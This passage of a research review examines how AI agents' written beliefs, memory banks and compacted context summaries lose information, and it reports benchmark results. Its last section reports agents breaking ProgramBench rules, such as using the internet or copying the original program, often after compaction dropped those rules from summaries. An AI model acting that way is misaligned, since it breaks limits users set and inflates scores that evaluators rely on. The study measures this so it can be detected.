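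*Belief Memory* uses a similar case to describe what it calls self-reinforcing error. A typical memory system stores only the conclusion that the service failed and drops the other possibility. The agent then avoids the service, so it never makes the call that could prove the note wrong. The note also records no uncertainty, whereas a Gaussian laid over two peaks has a large variance that lets new readings move it quickly.

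### Written beliefs in place of history

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) measured how much agents lose when they work from a written belief. Its agent calls a model twice at each step. The first call rewrites the belief using the old belief, the last action and its result. The second chooses an action based on the new belief, without access to the history.

The researchers tested three models on 40 tasks in each of five settings: Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, two guessing games played by asking questions, and diagnosing a customer's faulty product. When the models had only their written beliefs instead of the full history, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though some settings showed little or no gap. Where the gap was significant, models that wrote beliefs but also kept the history generally did better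 than models with the beliefs alone, so the main harm came from losing the history and not from writing the beliefs.

Lidayan and colleagues found two main causes of errors in the beliefs. One was faulty reasoning about a new observation, such as assuming that a secret code can't repeat a character. The other was false memories of earlier steps.

In one Mastermind game, the secret code was 4518 and R1's belief still allowed twelve codes. R1 guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were correct and in the right place, and that the other was not in the code. This left 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1's reasoning relied on feedback from a guess it had never made, and its new belief listed only 4527 and 4537. If the three codes were equally likely, the exact belief gives the true code a probability of one third and R1's gives it zero, so the KL divergence from the exact belief to R1's is infinite.

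The new belief also listed 1 and 8 as digits not in the code. Guessing 4527 next would have exposed the mistake, because the feedback would have fitted neither of the remaining codes. However, the belief didn't include the evidence behind each exclusion, so R1 could not have worked out which one was wrong. An agent with the full history could have recalculated which codes were possible. Lidayan and colleagues report that models correct themselves after contradictory observations but may not be able to make up for the wasted turns.

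Training reduced these losses. Lidayan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a game of guessing a three-character lock combination. Some agents earned an extra reward when their beliefs matched a program's calculation of which characters were still possible in each position. Agents trained with the full history made 9.7 wrong attempts per game on average. Agents that worked from beliefs made 10.8 when trained only on the game's outcome and 9.0 when trained with the extra reward.

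This is good evidence that more accurate beliefs improve play, but the reward penalised keeping impossible characters as well as dropping possible ones. It also scored each position separately, like a factored filter, so it did not account for links between positions. On a collaborative coding task, a more general reward, for beliefs from which the model could reconstruct the latest observation, raised the share of programs that passed every test from 31.4% to 35.6%. The share was 39.3% for agents with the full history.

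### Claims with stated confidence

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to maintain the belief and another to choose actions. The belief is a list of short claims, each with one of seven labels ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown". In one game, the belief listed a south exit as possible, then as confirmed after the agent opened a door.

They trained two small models on a text adventure and tested them on 200 new games of the same kind and 200 games of each of two other kinds. The table shows the average success rates.

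| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven labels | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Seven labels, no joint training of the belief model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary, no joint training of the summariser | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| No written belief, trained to act from the history | 58.3% | 74.0% |

The full system beat the plain summary by about 34 points, but much of that difference comes from training. Without joint training of the belief model, labelled claims beat plain summaries by about 12 points, and some of that gain could come from dividing the text into separate claims. Comparing seven labels with two is more informative because both versions had joint training. The extra labels added 4.5 points for one model and 14 for the other. Singh and colleagues did not test a version with the same claims and training but no labels.

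Singh and colleagues also checked whether the labels were calibrated, meaning that claims given a certain probability are true about that often. They converted the labels to probabilities and had another language model judge which claims were true. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. Both figures are above 0.25, the score an agent would get by always answering 50%, although they describe the score as below 0.25 throughout.

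Part of the problem is that they counted "unknown" as a probability of zero. The judge found that 68% of claims with this label were true early on and 54% later. Counting "unknown" as 50% would have reduced the average squared error for these claims from 0.68 early on and 0.54 later to 0.25 in both cases. By contrast, at least 95% of "confirmed" claims were true. The labels therefore identify reliable claims well, but a low label is poor evidence that a claim is false. Training may have encouraged this underconfidence because it rewarded spreading claims evenly over the seven labels. Singh and colleagues consider underconfidence safer than overconfidence because an agent in doubt will keep gathering evidence. In the opening example, such an agent would call the service again.

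### Keeping the alternatives

BeliefMem, the system in *Belief Memory*, stores "down for good" and "rate-limited" as separate conclusions about the same question. Each has a score $p$. When a new observation supports a conclusion, a language model estimates the strength of the evidence, Δ, and the score becomes

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\big[\,1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\,\big]$$

New conclusions start with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. If "down for good" starts at 0.7 and two more timeouts each have a strength of 0.5, its score rises to 0.85 and then to 0.925. When an observation supports a rival conclusion, the score drops to 0.25, however high it was.

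*Belief Memory* acknowledges that these scores are not calibrated probabilities. They need not add up to one, and they depend on the order of the evidence. If three observations supporting a shutdown are followed by one supporting rate limiting, rate limiting scores highest, but if the order is reversed, the shutdown does. The lower-scoring conclusion stays in memory, though, so later evidence can raise its score again.

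On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, an agent completed 59.9% of tasks with BeliefMem, 54.0% with ReadAgent (the best rival memory system), and 22.4% without any memory. The researchers then removed parts of BeliefMem. The second test in the table, LoCoMo, consists of questions about long conversations, with answers scored by how many words they share with the correct ones.

| What the agent sees | ALFWorld success | LoCoMo score |
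|---|---|---|
| All stored alternatives with scores | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| All stored alternatives without scores | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Only the most likely conclusion | 28.7% | 22.6 |

On ALFWorld, most of the loss came from removing the alternatives, whereas on LoCoMo most of it came from hiding the scores. However, the version with only one conclusion did much worse on ALFWorld than ReadAgent, which doesn't keep rival conclusions either, so it must have lost something besides uncertainty, possibly because the memory combines records from many households. If a mug was in a cabinet in one home and on a desk in another, deleting either location would remove a useful fact rather than a rival hypothesis.

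The ALFWorld experiment also doesn't test self-reinforcing error, because the researchers built the memory from expert demonstrations before testing began. In a separate experiment that comes closer, they planted 102 wrong conclusions in the memory and then supplied ten observations for each, some correct and some misleading. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many errors as a memory that stored one conclusion at a time, and needed 4.75 updates on average. But this experiment doesn't test whether an agent would look for correcting evidence, which the agent in the opening example fails to do.

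On 211 questions from LoCoMo, the share of cases in which the correct conclusion scored highest rose to 87.7% as evidence accumulated. This measures ranking, not calibration, since a correct conclusion can rank first with a score of 0.6 or 0.99.

### Hypotheses stored as vectors

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *LAMB* that listing hypotheses in text uses up limited space, because each alternative has to repeat the evidence it shares with the others. In two of Lidayan and colleagues' guessing games, Gemini's written beliefs copied every answer word for word and grew longer than the histories they replaced.

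Separate claims also lose the links between facts, as a factored filter does. If a mug is either in the cabinet or in the sink, two independent claims of 50% still allow it to be in both places or in neither. Ding and colleagues avoid this by giving each hypothesis its own consistent set of predictions:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_Q) = \sum_{i} w_i \prod_{q} p_i(y_q)$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_Q$ are facts about the world, $w_i$ is the weight of hypothesis $i$, and $p_i(y_q)$ is the probability that it gives to a particular value of fact $q$. If one hypothesis puts the mug in the cabinet and the other puts it in the sink, both impossible combinations get a probability of zero. (A written summary could achieve the same by stating that the mug is in exactly one of the two places.)

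LAMB stores its hypotheses as vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of text. One part of the memory holds the shared evidence, and eight vectors hold the competing hypotheses. After each action, the system measures how well each hypothesis predicted the result compared with the average. A trained network uses these differences to update the vectors, and the system then recalculates their weights. This resembles a particle filter with eight particles, but without resampling or Bayes' rule.

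It is unclear whether each vector represents a distinct hypothesis. When Ding and colleagues fed the vectors to the language model one at a time, any two shared only about three of their ten most likely output words. The vectors therefore differ, but they may not correspond to coherent alternatives.

With Qwen3-8B, LAMB completed 92.5% of ALFWorld tasks within 30 actions, while PABU completed 86.5%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the figures were 83.5% and 61.5%. LAMB's training used true facts from the simulators, which agents elsewhere may not have. Removing individual parts shows more clearly what the hypotheses contribute. The table shows success within 50 actions on 200 ALFWorld tasks.

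| Version of LAMB | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 95.5% |
| Without the alternative hypotheses | 90.5% |
| Without the shared evidence | 93.5% |
| No memory available when choosing actions | 82.0% |
| Twelve vectors without this structure | 51.5% |

The hypotheses added five percentage points, or ten tasks. An agent with no memory still completed 82% of the tasks, so ALFWorld leaves limited room for a better belief to improve the score. The version with unstructured vectors did much worse than the agent with no memory. Its low score probably came from a training failure and shouldn't count as evidence for keeping hypotheses.

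*PABU* shows that structured memory and extra supervision can produce large gains without tracking rival hypotheses. The agent's memory contains the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage and a selection of past observations. The paper states that this is not a probabilistic estimate. PABU completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, a 23.9% improvement on the best earlier model that read full histories. Both learned from the same demonstrations, but PABU's training added labels for progress and for which observations to keep.

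Comparisons between these systems are also unreliable because results depend heavily on the set-up. When Ding and colleagues tested BeliefMem on ALFWorld with a much smaller model and a limit of 30 actions, it completed 6% of tasks. With the full history and no special training, the same small model completed 24% and Gemini 3 Flash completed 97.5%, more than LAMB.

### Rewarding clear summaries

Liu and colleagues train agents to write summaries that leave the model less uncertain. This could encourage the problem that the other systems try to prevent, since a summary can reduce uncertainty by leaving out an alternative. The study's results suggest that the effect depends on what the model has to be certain about.

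On questions about 56,000-token texts, training only on correct answers gave 80.5% accuracy. Adding a reward for certainty about the final answer lowered accuracy to 78.2%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to premature confidence. Rewarding certainty about the agent's progress and what it still needed to find out raised accuracy to 83.0%. This second reward allows the model to remain unsure of the answer. If a summary clearly states that the service may be down or rate-limited, the model can be certain that it still needs to find out which.

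In another test, the agent had to answer 16 questions by searching a database. MEM1, an existing summarising agent, averaged 1.97 correct answers, and Liu and colleagues' training method raised this to 2.43. But Lidayan and colleagues reached 2.47 by retraining MEM1 from a different starting model, without any reward for certainty, so Liu and colleagues' improvement could easily come from details of the training.

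### Errors over many updates

Liu and colleagues' experiments cover by far the most rewrites. The table gives the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter model on texts of different lengths, assuming one rewrite for every 5,000 tokens.

| Length of text | Rewrites | Trained on answers only | With the reward for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 tokens | about 2 | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| 112,000 tokens | about 22 | 79.7% | 82.8% |
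| 896,000 tokens | about 180 | 74.2% | 79.7% |
| 3.5 million tokens | about 700 | 71.9% | 75.2% |

Without the extra reward, accuracy fell by about nine points over some 700 rewrites. A constant loss of less than 0.02% per rewrite would explain this. Planted facts disappeared much faster in the compaction experiments, but here the agent knows the question while it reads, so it can ignore nearly everything else. It also only has to find a few supporting facts, which is easier than keeping several explanations open in a summary.

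Ding and colleagues tested memory over fewer updates. An agent saw what was at a location, then took up to eight actions that did not mention it again. A reader given the agent's memory had to pick the original observation from four options. With LAMB or the full history, the reader was right every time after eight updates. With PABU, it was right 42% of the time immediately and 33% after eight updates, compared with 25% for guessing. So most of the loss came at the first update, as in Dennis and colleagues' experiment with coding conversations. The test had only 24 cases, though, and PABU is designed to discard observations that seem irrelevant to the task.

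Both experiments measure whether an agent retains evidence, not whether it keeps the right probabilities for competing explanations. Singh and colleagues measured calibration for only about 15 steps, and none of Lidayan and colleagues' runs lasted more than 20. Code-breaking games would allow a longer and more direct test. A program can list every code that still fits the feedback, so researchers could compare the agent's written belief with that list after each rewrite and count how often the belief excludes the true code.

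## Controlled experiments: lessons rewritten after every task

The memories in the previous section mostly served a single task. Many agents also keep a memory bank, a store of written lessons that they carry from task to task and revise with experience. After a purchase in an online shop, for example, an agent might note that it should choose the size and colour before clicking "Buy Now". For *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 218 papers on agent memory from 2023 to 2025. They describe turning experience into reusable knowledge and skills as a way for agents to improve themselves.

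A memory bank may get worse over time because of bad experience or because of the rewriting itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, separated these causes by giving models the same experience on different schedules.

### Same evidence, different schedules

In one-pass consolidation, the model reads all past episodes together and writes its lessons once. In grouped consolidation, it does this separately for each type of task, and a program joins the results. In streamed consolidation, it reads a few episodes at a time and revises its existing lessons after each batch, as a working agent would have to.

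On ALFWorld, the household tasks from the previous section, streaming scored 17 to 38 points lower than processing the whole pool at once. Grouping by task type also did better than mixing the types.

Most of the other tests use puzzles that Zhang and colleagues generated. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model writes a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring. The generator also supplies correct solutions, so the researchers could make sure the model learned only from good evidence.

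In the best-known experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory, then tried the puzzles again. With lessons from one-pass consolidation, it solved at least 18. After ten rounds of streaming, it solved 10.

One streamed memory helps explain the drop. After ten passes over 19 puzzles, it held only one entry, a recipe for finding a frame, erasing everything outside it and hollowing out the objects inside. On a new puzzle that required only erasing every object of one colour, GPT-5.4 followed the recipe and produced an empty grid. Without the memory, it solved the puzzle in eight lines of code.

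The fall from 19 to 10 probably overstates the harm. The researchers chose these puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them once, and it might have failed some on a second try even without a memory. When they repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass consolidation and 55.8% with streaming. This gap is about three puzzles instead of eight or nine, but is still too large to attribute to chance.

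They also ran a larger test on 33 puzzles, again ten times.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Streamed, one pass | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Streamed, ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one pass, average accuracy had hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 now failed the same third of the puzzles in every run. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The memory seems to have made the model more consistent, both when its lessons fitted the puzzle and when they didn't. After ten passes, it solved only 20 puzzles at least once, and it solved those about 64% of the time.

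The first row shows 33 out of 33 because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They say GPT-5.4 solved each one without memory at least half the time. However, 58.5% of 33 is 19.3 puzzles per run, exactly the average for the full test of 50, so the set probably includes every puzzle it solved even once. Ten new runs without memory might therefore also fail to solve some of them. The comparison also leaves out any of the other 17 puzzles that the memory may have helped to solve.

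### Rise and decline

Memory banks often help at first. On ScienceWorld, the simulated science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined through the hundredth update, sometimes falling below the score without memory. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, success fell from 64% with lessons from 8 examples to 20% with lessons from 128, which was no better than with no memory.

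Starting with good lessons didn't prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 condensed 768 successful ALFWorld runs into ten lessons. The smaller model Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 test tasks with these lessons and 19 without them. After GPT-5-nano had rewritten the lessons 200 times, reading six more episodes each time, Qwen3.5-27B completed only 22 tasks.

After 20 rewrites, the bank still held varied advice, such as that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. After 200, that advice was gone, and 21 of the 38 entries included a reminder to light objects with the desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 tasks. Two entries were identical. The bank had lost variety much as a particle filter does when copies of a few particles replace the rest. But GPT-5-nano is much weaker than GPT-5.4, so the result may mainly show that a poor editor makes good notes worse.

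Zhang and colleagues also let newer models manage their own memory through the coding agent OpenCode, where they could inspect, revise and delete entries. The table shows accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

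All four models declined from their best score, but some decline is expected because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its score without memory. The 22-point falls for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better after 400 steps than with no memory, so the decline doesn't always cancel the benefit of memory.

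The decline also seems to level off, though 400 steps may be too few to tell. In ten runs in which GPT-5.4 had to revise its lessons after every puzzle, accuracy averaged 51.8% after 100 steps, 41.0% after 200 and 43.2% after 400, compared with 38.6% without memory. With batches of 32 puzzles, which require far fewer rewrites, the averages were 56.2%, 50.4% and 59.0%.

### How the lessons go wrong

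Zhang and colleagues identify three ways rewriting spoils lessons. One is grouping experiences that don't belong together. For example, an entry about keeping only the objects inside a frame picked up extra steps for finding a matching shape outside the frame and using its colour to mark the centre of the inner object. None of the six puzzle types works this way. GPT-5.4 could tell the types apart when it was free to choose which episodes to keep, but its collection covered all six only after it had seen 568 examples.

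Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. One ScienceWorld entry recommended using a lighter, a fire or an oven to change a substance's state, although some state-change tasks involve freezing. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a bank that combined lessons from all the tasks so far built up over-general entries about five times as fast as banks started afresh for each task. Another language model judged which entries were over-general.

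The third problem is overfitting, where a lesson fits past cases too closely. When every puzzle came from one family, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Similarly, one ALFWorld entry for heating tasks has the agent put the hot mug in the cabinet, although other heating tasks require a countertop or a shelf.

Rewriting a lesson can make it worse even when there is no new information. GPT-5-mini rewrote its lesson from a single puzzle 50 times. The puzzle was to recolour the largest object. The first version of the lesson mentioned "max size", but the last referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without specifying which attribute to measure. The model kept seeing the same puzzle, so an exact belief would not have changed.

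Scores attached to lessons can also become misleading. ExpeL, a memory system that counts votes for each lesson, began one run with a specific rule about examining one object with another, which had 28 votes. After 200 updates, the same slot had 99 votes, but its text had become general advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal. The system had kept the old votes each time the model replaced the text, so the total included votes for earlier versions of the lesson.

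A single bad entry can do a lot of harm. One WebShop bank included a workflow for moving to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no rule for when to give up. Deleting it raised the number of successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 18 to 23 with GPT-5-mini. These results come from only one run of each version.

### Which part of the update does the damage

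To find the harmful step, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons after each puzzle. The table shows accuracy on the 50-puzzle test after 400 steps.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its old lessons | 43.2% |
| Read its old lessons but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Read its old lessons, add new ones and delete old ones | 64.0% |
| Add new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
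| Write no lessons and keep the original solutions | 76.6% |

They conclude that rewriting entries in place is the most damaging single step. The table doesn't clearly support this. Forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by only 7 points, and hiding the old lessons as well raised it by another 20. Letting the model base new lessons on old, imperfect ones seems at least as harmful. The three middle rows appear to come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

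When the model couldn't see its old lessons, it wrote each new one directly from the evidence, so mistakes in one lesson couldn't carry over into the next. Accuracy stayed between 70% and 72% from step 100 to step 400, about the same as the 70.4% it reached when it kept the original episodes as descriptions in words instead of code. A single compression therefore reduced accuracy only slightly here. Most of the loss came from working from earlier lessons, or, in Boyen and Koller's terms, from inherited error rather than new error.

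Hiding the old lessons from the model isn't a practical remedy, because the model then can't avoid repeating them. In a version with batches of eight puzzles, the lesson bank grew to almost five times as many entries as when the model could see the old ones, and eventually overflowed the context window.

### Keeping the episodes

Keeping past episodes usually worked at least as well as turning them into lessons. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 91% of tasks with the full set of episodes in its input, 75% with the best of three lesson-writing systems and 52% with no memory. But on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email, Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with one system's lessons than with any selection of episodes.

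Outside the puzzles, these "raw" episodes were usually summaries too, one per episode. In those cases, the comparison is between compressing each episode once and compressing the results repeatedly. The two kinds of memory also differ in size.

When agents could choose between keeping episodes, deleting them and writing lessons, they mostly kept the episodes. Over 400 puzzle steps, free choice generally beat forced rewriting with both models tested. The saved episodes alone gave nearly the full benefit, and the lessons alone gave none. But in the ten-run repeats, free choice did not reliably beat forced rewriting. It was ahead by 6 points with single-puzzle batches and behind by 8 with batches of eight. The benefit probably comes from having the episodes available when solving a puzzle, and letting the model choose doesn't guarantee that they will be.

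Some of the harm also comes from how much the solver trusts the lessons. When Zhang and colleagues automatically improved the solver's prompt but left a badly degraded memory unchanged, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The new prompt included an instruction to treat stored strategies as tentative and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning. The measured decline therefore depends partly on the prompt. Input length matters much less, since padding the input to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points.

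All these scores depend on how well a particular model uses the memory and, like retention, they don't show how far the memory is from ideal. The puzzles would allow that comparison, because 13 short entries could describe all six selection rules and all seven changes. Researchers could give the solver that list and see how much of the shortfall comes from poor lessons. Most real work has no such complete set of rules, so an agent may have more reason to keep individual cases there.

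### Sudden collapse and itemised updates

Rewriting can also destroy a memory in a single step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Agentic Context Engineering* when they tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model rewrites its whole memory each time, on AppWorld. At step 60 the memory had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. One step later it had 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% achieved without any memory.

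Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw something similar in an ALFWorld run. After 168 updates, each with episodes of just one task type, Qwen3.5-27B completed 37 of 48 tasks with the memory bank, compared with 19 without memory. The next update merged all 50 entries into one, cutting the text by 96%, and the score fell to 24.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed a system, ACE, to prevent such collapses. One model call attempts a task, another draws lessons from the result, and a third turns these into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the memory. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled, and the system removes near-duplicates by comparing their meaning. Because the model never regenerates the whole memory, one bad output can't erase it. The researchers report an average gain of 10.6% over other methods on agent tasks.

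But adding entries one by one doesn't ensure they are correct or useful. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran ACE for 400 steps on AppWorld, its score fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5.

### Where failures arise over many sessions

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems on simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. Each history had 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. In the first eight sessions, the user stated facts such as a library membership number. Later sessions contained similar facts about other people, as well as changes to some of the user's own details.

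The experiments measured four kinds of failure. The memory could lose a fact, or keep it while the agent became worse at answering with it. The agent could also give an outdated value, and replacing the model that maintained the memory could cause further losses. The table gives results for GPT-6 Luna, with 18 histories for each system. The last column shows results when the weaker GPT-4o mini took over the memory after session 30.

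| Type of memory | Facts lost | Drop in accuracy on stored facts | Outdated answers | Extra facts lost after model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages, found by search | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| Notebook edited by the model | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Summary rewritten after every session | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Latest session in full, older ones summarised | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |

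The system that kept the latest session in full rarely gave outdated answers but lost nearly every fact the user stated only once. The searchable archive lost nothing, but the search often returned an old value or one belonging to someone else. They fail differently, so a single accuracy score could hide the failure that matters most for a given use.

Much of the loss came late. In the system that summarised older sessions, Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on facts fell from 91% at session 8 to 8% at session 50. In Dennis and colleagues' coding experiment, by contrast, most of the loss came in the first compaction cycle.

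The benchmark's rules probably contributed to this. They limited summaries to about 2% of the length of the history. If a summary was still more than 10% too long after a second attempt, a program cut off the end. In one history, the line naming the user's favourite cosmetics brand moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the summary as the text grew, then disappeared after repeated cuts.

The notebook avoided this rule but could fail just as suddenly. With GPT-4o mini, one update deleted 86 notes and left five. The agent later mistook a friend's favourite brand for the user's.

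A newer model didn't always preserve more. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over Haiku 4.5's summaries of older sessions, the memory lost 64 percentage points more of its facts than when Haiku 4.5 continued. As with the ALFWorld bank that GPT-5-nano rewrote, the quality of the memory moved towards what the new editor would have produced alone. Other results of this kind are less certain, such as the 24-point loss in the table, which has a standard deviation of 50 points across histories.

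To find where a failure began, Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions. The agent first used its memory normally. It then received the relevant entries from its own memory, which removed search failures. Finally, it received the relevant original passages, which also removed errors made in writing the memory. In one test, six of seven systems gave the wrong bank for the user's budgeting app. Three answered correctly once they had the right stored entries, so their searches had failed. The other three needed the original passages because their memories had lost the bank's name or its connection to the app.

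With the original passages alone, GPT-6 Luna answered at most 3% of questions wrongly. When the researchers mixed these passages into what the agent would normally have seen at session 50, it answered 13% wrongly with the rewritten summary and 2% with the searchable archive. A degraded summary can therefore omit good evidence and also interfere with the agent's use of it. These figures come from direct questions about invented histories. The agent did worse when it had to use a fact without being asked for it, such as when drafting an email.

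Keeping the complete history doesn't solve every problem either. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the full record and asked how many times a detail had changed. It answered correctly 92% of the time when the detail had six versions and 6% of the time when it had thirty. A program could have kept the answer in a single number by adding one at each change.

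## Controlled experiments: scores and rules on long tasks

A summary can lose many facts harmlessly if the agent still finishes its work properly. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested this on tasks that take an agent hours. Compaction often left the scores unchanged, but it removed many of the rules the agent was supposed to follow.

### One agent program, five ways of compacting

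The researchers ran every test in OpenCode. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can read about a million tokens, with GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model limited to 400,000. They also tried Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it rarely produced enough text to need compaction. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper, and a language model grades the code against a rubric.
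- In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The score is the share of tests that the new program passes.
- In PostTrainBench, the agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model for a particular test.

In the standard method, the model summarises its own work and the summary replaces the whole conversation, including the user's original request. Salle and colleagues compared this with four variants. The first also deleted old tool outputs. The second saved the full history in a file the agent could open later. The third removed older reasoning before the model wrote the summary. In the fourth, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summary.

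### Scores

Lowering the compaction threshold from 380,000 tokens to 160,000 raised the average number of compactions per run from about 0.7 to 5 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 2 to 15 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.8 to 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token context windows. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 and above, but 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score stayed flat, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

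The number of compactions alone doesn't explain the drop. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline after about eight. Newer models may write better summaries, or may have had more training in continuing from one. The count is also partly a result of poor performance, because GPT-5.3-Codex spent most of its longest runs repeating tests and rereading files.

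A high compaction threshold doesn't necessarily reduce information loss, either. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize inputs of 2,000 to 96,000 tokens. The input grew 48-fold, but the summaries became only about three times as long. If larger models behave similarly, waiting longer means fewer compactions, but each one discards more.

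None of the variants reliably beat the standard method. The table shows PaperBench scores at the 160,000-token threshold.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard summary | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Full history also saved to a file | little change | little change | about 0.24 |
| Older reasoning removed first | no loss | 0.43 | no loss |
| Summary written by Claude Haiku 4.5 | no clear loss | 0.43 | 0.18 |

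The smaller summariser, Haiku, lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 20 points and GPT-5.4's by 16, but it didn't clearly lower Claude Opus 4.6's, possibly because Haiku and Opus come from the same company. Developers therefore can't assume that a method tested on one model will suit another.

These results come from three papers, with two runs per paper for each setting, so the experiment could easily miss a loss of a few points. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid submission. Such failures were common on the other two benchmarks, though no compaction method consistently had more of them than the others.

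### Rules that disappear from the summary

ProgramBench's instructions contain three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program's code or binary, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appear once, in the user's first message. After a compaction, the agent can see them only if the summary repeats them.

Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check every summary for each of the three rules. On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, 2.41 after the fifteenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summarisation prompt asked for constraints that should persist. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries by hand and mostly agreed with Sonnet. Where they disagreed, Sonnet usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

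The first compaction removed 31% of the rules. Each later one removed an average of about 7% of the remaining rules up to the tenth, and about 5% after that. The first compaction also did the most damage in the coding conversations that Dennis and colleagues tested. But here the share of rules remaining shows no sign of levelling off well above zero.

Averages for the individual models differ widely.

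| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

These differences probably make the overall curve steeper than the loss within a typical run. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted far more often than Claude Opus 4.6 at low thresholds, so it probably wrote more of the later summaries. The average of 2.65 at the thirtieth compaction is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's average over all its summaries.

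### Whether lost rules lead to broken rules

An agent may obey a rule its summary omits, or break one it still has. Salle and colleagues state in their main discussion that cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules could not have started it. Their more detailed timing data supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6. On the two main programs, that model broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs, typically within the first 30 of about 1,400 steps.

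The GPT models show the opposite order. Of their 21 runs with violations, only one had a violation before the first compaction. In 15, the latest summary no longer contained the rule that the agent then broke. This doesn't show that the omission caused the violation, because these models left most rules out of most summaries anyway.

A fairer comparison uses only runs in which the agent had broken no rule before the first compaction. All the later violations in these runs were of the rule on internet use. Agents broke it after 23 of 1,309 summaries that omitted it (1.8%) and after 3 of 351 that stated it (0.9%). The rate is twice as high when the summary omits the rule, but with so few violations the difference could easily be due to chance. Cheating could also cause the omission, since an agent that is already breaking the rule may be less likely to restate it.

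Ordinary scores don't reflect this problem. Salle and colleagues rescored the ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. The original scores stayed within 0.07 of each task's average however often the agent compacted. The new scores fell from 0.03 below average in runs without compaction to 0.14 below with four to seven compactions and 0.28 below with 32 or more. Longer runs also give an agent more time to break a rule, so compaction may not explain the whole decline.

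### Progress on disk and evidence in the conversation

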